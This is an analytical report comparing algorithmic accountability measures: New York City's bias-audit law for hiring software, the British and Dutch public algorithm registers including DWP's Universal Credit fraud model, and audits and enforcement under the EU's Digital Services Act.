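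The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. No tribunal has ruled on these, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to differences of judgment when both reviews used the same documents. City staff had a written procedure for such reviews and technical experts in another department, but had hardly used either.

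How the city chose the companies matters even more than how many problems it found. It took all 32 names from the work of the Cornell researchers and the ACLU, and all 32 companies were known to have published audits. The city therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and none that had ignored the law and posted nothing.

For other cases the city relied on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would not have brought in many cases, because the city's guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was involved.

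*Null Compliance* argues that the department relies on complaints because the law gives it no power to start investigations itself. The Comptroller concluded that the law does give it this power and that the department rarely used it. The department also has a general power to issue subpoenas, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The lack of investigations therefore looks more like a choice than a legal limit, and the department explained it by citing its limited resources.

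The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, stronger reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. But it would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true but not very reassuring, because the department has mostly waited for complaints and the law hides non-compliance from outsiders.

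The department's attitude to enforcement has changed since Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale reports that the department has more money and staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools, pricing software and chatbots. In a speech that autumn, Levine said the city would regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare.

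### What it might cost to ignore the law

An employer deciding whether to skip an audit might compare the audit's price with the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the city checks the employer and by the chance that it then notices the problem.

*Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days. Because the first violation costs at most $500, the exact figure for one continuous violation is $546,500, before any separate penalties for missing notices. The Comptroller's figures suggest a one in 17 chance of noticing a problem. The other inputs are assumptions: a 10% chance of a check in any year, which is probably generous for the period the Comptroller reviewed, and an audit price of $20,000.

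| Days of violation penalised | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $3 |
| 30 | $44,000 | about $260 |
| 365 | $546,500 | about $3,200 |

On these assumptions, skipping the audit is much cheaper on average, even if the city imposes the largest fine on employers it catches. The expected fine would equal the price of the audit if the employer had a 3.7% chance of paying the maximum. The city could reach that probability without raising the fine. If it checked every covered employer every year and noticed only one problem in 17, the expected penalty would be about $32,000. The one-in-17 figure comes from defects in published audits. A missing audit should be easier to notice once the city knows that an employer uses a covered tool, but that is difficult to find out.

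The price of an audit may not be the main obstacle, however. A vendor can commission one audit for all its customers. If 20 employers shared the $20,000, each would pay $1,000, and even light enforcement might persuade them to comply. But a rejected applicant could still use the published figures against them in court. *Null Compliance* cites the 2023 settlement about older applicants, which was for $365,000. That is less than the theoretical maximum under Local Law 144 but far more than any fine the city was likely to impose.

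Federal policy may be changing this calculation. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the doctrine of disparate impact, which lets workers challenge a screening practice that disadvantages a group without proving intent. If federal agencies bring fewer such cases, a low ratio becomes less risky to publish. It also becomes less urgent to fix, because Local Law 144 leaves it to other bodies to act on the results. Workers could still sue, and the city's human rights commission could still act.

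### What changed in the market and in hiring

The clearest change is that a number of audits of hiring software now exist. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. The law places no duties on vendors, but five of the 19 audits that *Null Compliance* found in the first month came from them, presumably because their customers needed them. Because every audit has to report the same ratios, researchers could compare tools from 22 vendors, which few outsiders could have done before.

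Supporters can also point to the law's influence. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the nation, and Gerchick and colleagues group it with a New Jersey bill and Colorado's 2024 law as measures that call for regular checks of hiring software. Later lawmakers can learn from its faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one public place, standardizing their format, and registering each audit with the enforcing agency before an employer uses the tool. *Null Compliance* recommends defining covered tools by what they do, so that coverage no longer depends on how much weight an employer says it gives a score.

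A larger market for audits does not guarantee stricter ones, because the employer or vendor chooses the auditor. One auditing firm grades tools pass or fail on several standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no failing grade in its published audits. The firm may be lenient, or its clients may not publish audits that include failing grades.

There is much less evidence that any tool changed. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer used such tools elsewhere but said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York in order to comply. That is a change in practice, though the evidence is one company's unverified account, and its applicants now face human reviewers whose bias nobody measures. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law does most good by making employers stop and discuss what their software does. This is plausible, but such discussions would rarely leave a public record.

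The published audits are hard to compare from year to year, so they give little evidence of whether vendors are reducing bias. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they could not have shown any improvement since then. The reports also generally did not identify the software version. If a ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had fixed the model, the applicants had changed or the auditor had chosen different data. Several companies replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old one could still read it.

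None of these studies measured whether employers hired more fairly. A researcher with access to hiring records could test this, because the law applies to jobs in New York City but not to the same company's jobs in Chicago. The test would compare selection rates by sex and race in both cities before and after July 2023. If the gaps narrowed only in New York, the law would be a likely cause. If a company changed its software everywhere at once, the comparison would understate the effect. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may or may not cover applicants rejected using those tools.

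## Algorithm registers in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

The United Kingdom and the Netherlands each run a central public register of the algorithms that government bodies use, whereas New York City's bias audits are scattered across employers' websites. In both countries, auditors or campaigners have obtained inside information about some government algorithms, so the registers can be compared with what they found.

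### Britain's recording standard

The British government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021. Officials planned to start with tools that interact directly with the public, such as chatbots, and tools that affect decisions about people, according to *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), a post on the official blog Data in government.

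The standard was voluntary until 2024. The government announced a mandate for central departments that February and phased it in from March, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The detailed rules, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), did not come out until December. That may be why *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, dates the mandate to 2025. The mandate is government policy without statutory backing.

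The rule covers tools that have "a significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect, and tools that interact directly with the public. It applies to statistical models as well as AI. Its wording is close to what the US government dropped from its lists of presumed high-impact uses in 2025, and it too would cover the benefit office's fraud score. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, lets a department meet its commitment by publishing a record or showing how it plans to publish one.

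The mandate applies to all government departments. It also applies to arm's-length bodies (public bodies that ministers do not run directly) that provide public services or deal with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). It does not cover police forces. The technology department, DSIT, had received only two police records when it answered a freedom-of-information request, according to its *Response*.

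The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. The first is a short description for the public. In the second, the organisation names the team responsible and explains why it uses the tool, what it did before adopting it, what alternatives it considered, how staff review the output and how people can appeal. It then describes the model, the data, the risks and any impact assessments. Unlike the US inventory form, the template has a field for the model's performance.

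### From seven records to 136

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| March 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | More than 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

Under the voluntary standard, the register held only seven records in March 2024. Computer Weekly reported that eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office, which audits central government, that they were always or usually compliant with the standard. At least one of those eight had therefore published nothing. It may have had no relevant tools, or it may have interpreted compliance loosely.

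A year later, the Public Accounts Committee (2025), the MPs who examine government spending, published a report on AI in government. The committee found that too few departments were being open about their algorithms and cited the total of 33 records, according to The Stack's *UK gov’s AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The MPs asked for an update on compliance within six months.

Most of the growth came after the committee reported. The committee was not the only cause, since the mandate was already in force and officials had begun clearing a backlog before the report. But the mandate had existed for a year by then without producing many records. A deadline probably helped. The government promised that departments would publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025, and Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports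 that they did.

The Government Digital Service, which runs the register, overstates the result by calling it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Departments decided for themselves which tools were in scope, and the promise did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools that departments identified after March 2025. Britain has no independent count of government algorithms, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the 136 records.

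The records also vary greatly in importance, so a register could double in size without adding any tool that might lead to someone losing a benefit. One record describes the supercomputer the Met Office uses to forecast the weather. Another describes a tool that helps the vehicle standards agency choose which garages to inspect. A council's record covers software that identifies tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

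Tesseract collected the records from the government's website for *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, which gives the latest total and reports 73 public bodies among the publishers. The total is consistent with the official count of 125 in April. The breakdown is less certain, because Tesseract attributes six records to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), while Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 12.

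### The Universal Credit fraud model

One of those records describes a model that DWP had already used for more than four years. New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. After DWP let people apply for advances online, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. DWP introduced several controls, including a machine-learning model in 2021.

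The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP sends the high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP does not show the employee the risk score or say that the model made the referral. It also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk, so that staff do not assume every case they receive is suspicious. This design is better than showing investigators a high score and relying on them to stay impartial.

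DWP was much less willing to show how the model treated different groups. In an earlier parliamentary answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, it said it would not publish the results of its trials because fraudsters could use them. MPs asked for its latest fairness assessment "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

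The Public Law Project, a legal charity, eventually obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 through a freedom-of-information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, Computer Weekly reported in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP still had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The Public Accounts Committee drew on the charity's evidence when it concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, DWP agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

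### What the fairness analysis found

DWP published a new assessment in July 2025, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often those referrals were correct. A referral counted as correct if an employee then refused the advance.

The table shows the main results relative to a comparison group. The last two columns are illustrative because DWP does not publish how many requests the model refers. They are based on the assumption that the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from each comparison group and that staff refuse 20 of those 100, leaving 80 wrong referrals.

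| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct | Correct referrals per 10,000 | Wrong referrals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 40 | 127 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 32 | 248 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 44 | 183 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 4 | 79 |
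| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 4 | 33 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and was right about them much less often. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The nationality result is harder to judge. The model referred foreign nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and the referrals were correct about equally often for both groups. In DWP's favour, a referral was therefore as good a reason to look at a foreign applicant as at a British one. But in the illustration, wrong referrals are also more than twice as common among foreign nationals, so an honest foreign applicant is much more likely to be referred than an honest British one.

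DWP considered an outcome "good" if a group's likelihood of being referred and the likelihood that those referrals were correct moved in the same direction. Couples passed this test because the model referred them less often and was also right about them less often. But a referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct for a couple as for a single claimant. In the illustration, couples face almost as many wrong referrals as single claimants but only a fifth as many correct ones. DWP promised to address the disparities by age and nationality but treated this one as evidence that the model was working.

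The measure of correctness also overstates the model's accuracy for foreign applicants if employees refuse them too readily. Hiding the risk score from employees does not solve this, because they still review the applicant's information.

Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test. DWP requires a response rate of at least 70%, and too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. In evidence to MPs that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International argued that DWP might have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could partly solve the problem by surveying a random sample of applicants and following up those who did not reply.

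The measured harm is small for honest applicants whom staff approved. Their median wait was one day, while requests that no fraud control flagged were typically paid the same day. This figure excludes honest applicants whom staff wrongly refused. They can reapply or appeal, but the assessment includes no estimate of how many there were.

### What the department did next

DWP kept the model running and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. It described retraining as part of normal maintenance, so the model might have changed anyway, but in the assessment it cited the disparities by age and nationality as a reason for this particular retraining. That is better evidence of a link between an assessment and a change than exists for most of the changes in the US inventories, although a promise to retrain does not show that the disparities shrank. Trendall reported in April 2026 that DWP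 would explain the changes in an "effectiveness assessment" that year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to the Public Accounts Committee in July, is about that assessment.

The model's benefits are also smaller than readers of DWP's publicity may think. DWP often says the model is about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud. But its most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is at most about £700 per refusal, before subtracting the cost of the model, which DWP has not disclosed. The other controls accounted for most of the fall in fraud.

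DWP added the model to the public register on 16 December 2025, about five months after it published the fairness assessment. The entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, explains how staff handle referrals and what would lead DWP to retrain the model. On bias, it mostly repeats the assessment's conclusion and links to the assessment. DWP withheld 17 fields under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Withholding the details of the training data is understandable, since a fraudster might learn from them which answers to avoid, but the case for withholding the model's version number is less clear.

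People can complain to a regulator if they think a public body has misused that exemption in answering a freedom-of-information request. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the register has no such complaints process, which leaves departments "marking their own homework". The charity got the first evidence of bias through the freedom-of-information system.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, reached a more favourable conclusion about the model after visiting DWP and seeing classified information. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" and closed the case. This is reassuring about deliberate discrimination, but it is consistent with the disparity that DWP measured.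 A model that never receives an applicant's nationality can still refer foreigners more often if it uses information that differs between foreigners and Britons, such as the length of a person's history in the country. Because the evidence is classified, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the IMA looked into this.

DWP still gives narrow answers about its use of AI. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures. The reply is consistent with the register entry only if an employee's review of a suspicious request does not count as an investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's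 *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model, to choose which existing claims staff should review.

### The Dutch register and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. For years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often because of small paperwork mistakes, and demanded back sums that many could not pay. A risk model helped choose which applications officials should check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

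Parents could not have known that the model existed, let alone that it used their nationality. A public register lets people find out that a model exists, and the Dutch government opened one in December 2022. Some entries, such as Amsterdam's for Smart Check, also describe how the tool works.

The Dutch interior ministry wanted officials to think about discrimination before they build a system, so it commissioned a human rights assessment from researchers at Utrecht University, who published it in 2021. A team from different disciplines works through four sets of questions: why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, how staff will act on the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. If the algorithm would infringe a right, the team must consider whether the aim justifies this and whether a less intrusive method would work. The assessment produces a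 reasoned argument instead of a score like that of Canada's questionnaire, which makes it harder to pass by collecting points but also harder for an outsider to check.

In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling for the assessment to be compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The motion put political pressure on ministers but was not law. Public bodies also had no statutory duty to use the register when it opened. European data protection law did require them to assess high-risk uses of personal data, and the EU's AI Act has since added a rights assessment for some high-risk systems.

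### What the Netherlands Court of Audit found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, can demand information that does not appear in the register. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it checked nine systems against basic requirements for governance, models and data, privacy, and information security. Three met all the requirements.

One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crimes are likely to occur. The police had not checked it for bias. Police data partly reflect where officers have patrolled before, so predictions based on them can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. The auditors did not choose the nine systems at random, so the failure rate of two thirds does not apply to Dutch government algorithms in general.

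For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and received details of 433 systems, many of them still experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register.

Almost two years after the register opened, it listed only 5% of the AI systems that government organisations reported to the court. The share of all government AI may have been even lower, since the court relied on organisations to report their own systems. The 5% figure is not a compliance rate either, because registration was not a legal duty and some of the systems were minor or unfinished. The British government could run a similar survey and compare the answers with its 136 records.

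### Systems that stopped

The best-known withdrawals in the Netherlands followed investigations by people who had more information than a register entry. In 2021, Rotterdam stopped using a model that ranked welfare recipients for fraud checks. That same year, the city's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results. The national student finance agency stopped using a risk profile in 2023 after journalists found that most of the students accused of cheating on their housing grants through its use had a migration background. A later review for the agency confirmed indirect discrimination, and the government apologised and promised compensation. Amsterdam ended Smart Check as a result of its own pilot.

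In Britain, DWP committed to retraining the advances model because of its own fairness analysis, after a charity and a parliamentary committee had pressed it to publish that analysis. The model's register entry appeared after the commitment, so the entry cannot have prompted it. There appears to be no documented case in either country of an organisation withdrawing or altering a system because somebody read about it in a register.

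## Risk assessments and audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to assess their own services, as Canada's directive requires of departments, and to hire outside auditors, as New York's law requires of employers. It also lets a regulator fine a company hundreds of millions of euros. The heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Wikipedia and the shopping site Temu. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services one by one and supervises them.

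### From risk assessment to fine

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the DSA's formal name, each of these companies must:

1. Assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design or use of its service, including its algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and products, and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. The company must consider how its recommender system, the software that picks the next video or product for each user, affects them.
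2. Carry out a further assessment before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks.
3. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.
4. Pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has complied with the DSA.
5. Publish the assessment, the audit report and its response to the auditor's recommendations, with redactions for sensitive information.

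Auditors must not charge fees that depend on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a copy of the legal text. The Commission can demand internal data, order temporary measures and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Outsiders know how many audits to expect because the Commission publishes the list of designated services, unlike in New York. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found reports for 23 of the 25 services (92%) that had to have an audit in the 2025 round. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published reports by December 2025, but the Commission had designated both later than most, so their reports may only have been late.

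Self-classification survives in the second duty, because the company makes the first decision about whether a new feature could have a "critical impact".

### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in Spain and France. Users earned points for watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* confirms that TikTok launched the rewards programme without first assessing its risks.

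The European Commission's list of enforcement actions shows that the case moved quickly. The Commission asked TikTok for information on 17 April. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. By 24 April TikTok had suspended the programme. On 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings began, the Commission made TikTok's commitments legally binding. TikTok had committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

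This change is easier to trace to a mandate than most. TikTok had only just launched the programme and presumably wanted to keep it, but gave it up within two days of a formal threat. A budget cut or software update is very unlikely to explain that timing. The Commission also cited the missing assessment in its case, whereas a US agency can mark a tool "retired" in its inventory without giving a reason.

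The case does not show whether assessments are any good, because TikTok had not written one. If it had produced a superficial assessment and launched anyway, the Commission would have had to dispute its contents, which has taken much longer in later cases. The Commission was also worried that the rewards were addictive, and it might have acted on that ground alone. The withdrawal does not show that anyone spent less time on TikTok, since the ordinary app was still available.

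Auditors did not use the case to set a threshold for other companies. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audits from the first round, which companies published in late 2024. At least three of the audits, for AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do an extra assessment, but none of the three identified a feature that should have had one. A year later, according to KPMG, auditors were still asking for better documentation of how companies assess new products.

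### Passed, failed or not judged

For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. In the 2025 round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion is a poor guide to what auditors found. The social media site X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations, even though its auditor had not given a negative opinion on any individual duty.

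The opinions on individual duties are more informative. The table shows KPMG's 2025 percentages. KPMG itself audits platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audits look.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems, advertising and other factors affect the risks | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
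| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Take measures against the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| All audited duties | 79% | 15% | 6% | Left out |

Auditors were much more willing to approve a company's record-keeping than its analysis. They were also more willing to fail a company when they had something definite to check. The DSA requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it. Of the opinions on that duty, 43% were negative, compared with 5% of those on assessing systemic risks. The difference probably arises because a missing notification is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, not because platforms are much worse at sending notifications.

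Across all duties, negative opinions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Some of the improvement may be real, but the percentages appear to exclude every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the rate can fall even if a platform changes nothing. For example, if an auditor would fail a platform on ten of 100 duties but declines to judge five of those ten because the Commission is investigating them, the failure rate drops from 10% to about 5% (five of 95).

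Auditors do decline for this reason. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on parts of their risk assessment and mitigation. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook. EY explained that the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law, and Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public gets no audit opinion on the questions that most worried the Commission.

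X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did judge duties that the Commission was investigating, and it was the only auditor in the first round to fail a company on risk management. One of FTI's criticisms was that X counted its policy of leaving more borderline posts online, but showing them to fewer people, only as a safeguard, without considering the risks of leaving the posts up. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on duties under investigation. X had a legal right to change auditors, and its reasons are not public, but the switch probably contributed to the fall in negative opinions.

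### What the reports measure

Companies report a good deal of activity but rarely give the figures needed to judge the risk. TikTok, for example, reported in its 2026 assessment that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that it is unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of such videos if users had posted 80 million, but about 25% if they had posted 300 million.

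The audits provide little evidence of how well companies assessed their risks. Albert found that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Holznagel, who read most of the same reports, found the same pattern in EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected YouTube's criteria for scoring risks, but its report does not show that it questioned those criteria or looked for risks that YouTube had missed.

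Recommender systems are the clearest example of the problem, because a service can pass its audit on recommender duties although nobody has tested what it recommends to a 14-year-old. These duties mainly require a service to explain in plain language what determines its recommendations and to offer a version that does not use profiling. According to KPMG, no service received a negative opinion on them in 2025, compared with between 13% and 25% of opinions the year before. In the first round of audits, EY stated that it gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

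*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces this to methods that auditors borrowed from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. Those methods suit an accounting control that works the same way every day, but a recommender system responds differently to each user. The researchers found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They propose creating simulated users and recording what the algorithm shows them. Earlier research that they cite shows that a company's own account is not enough. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

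The risk assessments have changed somewhat from year to year. In 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir, most companies compared their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission had published in July 2025. Snapchat added the risks of under-13s using its service and of criminals recruiting children. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce but mostly treated them as something users bring in from elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating such images from X's own chatbot, Grok.

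The civil liberties group Liberties compared the 2024 and 2025 reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies describe and address threats to elections and civic debate. Companies had not published all their 2026 documents by 1 December, so 2025 is the latest round with a full count of audit opinions.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The table separates the main cases that ended in a decision by the duty involved.

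| Company | Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Assessment before launch | Binding commitment to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards, August 2024 |
| Temu | Risk assessment | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Risk assessment and mitigation | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| X | Transparency, including its public archive of advertisements | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Meta | Reporting of illegal content, and complaints | Binding commitments |

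The Temu decision is the most informative about the quality of assessments. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the company's 2024 assessment: it relied on general information about online shopping, seriously underestimated how often customers came across illegal products, and did not properly examine how Temu's recommender system and paid influencers could spread them. The Commission had also arranged a kind of measurement that most assessments and audits lack, in which an independent organisation bought products from the site. A very high percentage of the phone chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child.

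AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in risk assessment and product safety (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company had until 20 October to submit a plan to correct the breach.

These cases took far longer than the TikTok Lite case. The Commission needed about 19 months from opening proceedings to fine Temu, and 28 months to fine AliExpress. TikTok could switch off one new feature within days, while a marketplace has to change how it checks sellers and products. Proving that an assessment is missing is also much easier than proving that it is inadequate.

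The fine led Temu to promise a better assessment in an action plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October 2026. Three weeks later, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were also too weak. Temu asked sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often did not check them, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). The Commission could check whether shoppers are any safer by repeating the same test purchases after Temu carries out its plan and buying similar goods from another marketplace for comparison.

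In several other risk cases, the Commission has issued preliminary findings, which the companies can still contest. It called Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", according to Sarah K's post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). Other findings concern endless scrolling and autoplay on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, and children's access to pornography sites. In November the Commission found that TikTok's recommendations risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

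On 3 December, the European Commission issued *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including ones that use AI-generated images of public figures. The risk appeared in Meta's first four annual assessments and "remained largely unchanged" over that time. This is the most troubling finding for supporters of yearly assessments because, if it stands, Meta described the problem for years without doing enough about it.

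The Commission is extending these duties to AI products. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings duties in addition to the separate EU duties on general-purpose AI models.

### Auditing without a settled standard

The audits' design is a deeper problem than the auditors' timidity. The DSA does not define how thorough a risk assessment must be, or how much evidence an auditor needs to approve one. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as in New York. If the auditor fills the gaps in the law with the company's definitions, the audit shows only that the company met its own standard.

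Holznagel shows that this happened at Facebook. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so EY's criteria were the text of the law and, where available, Meta's definitions. Facebook, for instance, took "timely" handling of a user's complaint to mean 72 hours. Checking whether Facebook answered within 72 hours does not settle whether 72 hours is fast enough. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a rule about influencers' advertising and found that all eight had passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the rule differently.

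Holznagel nevertheless thinks the law is right to leave room for interpretation. On this view, companies, auditors, regulators and outside critics each interpret a vague duty, and their repeated disagreements gradually produce a shared standard. Solarova and colleagues add that a rigid standard written too early might not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms. It would be unfair to expect settled benchmarks after two or three rounds of a new kind of audit.

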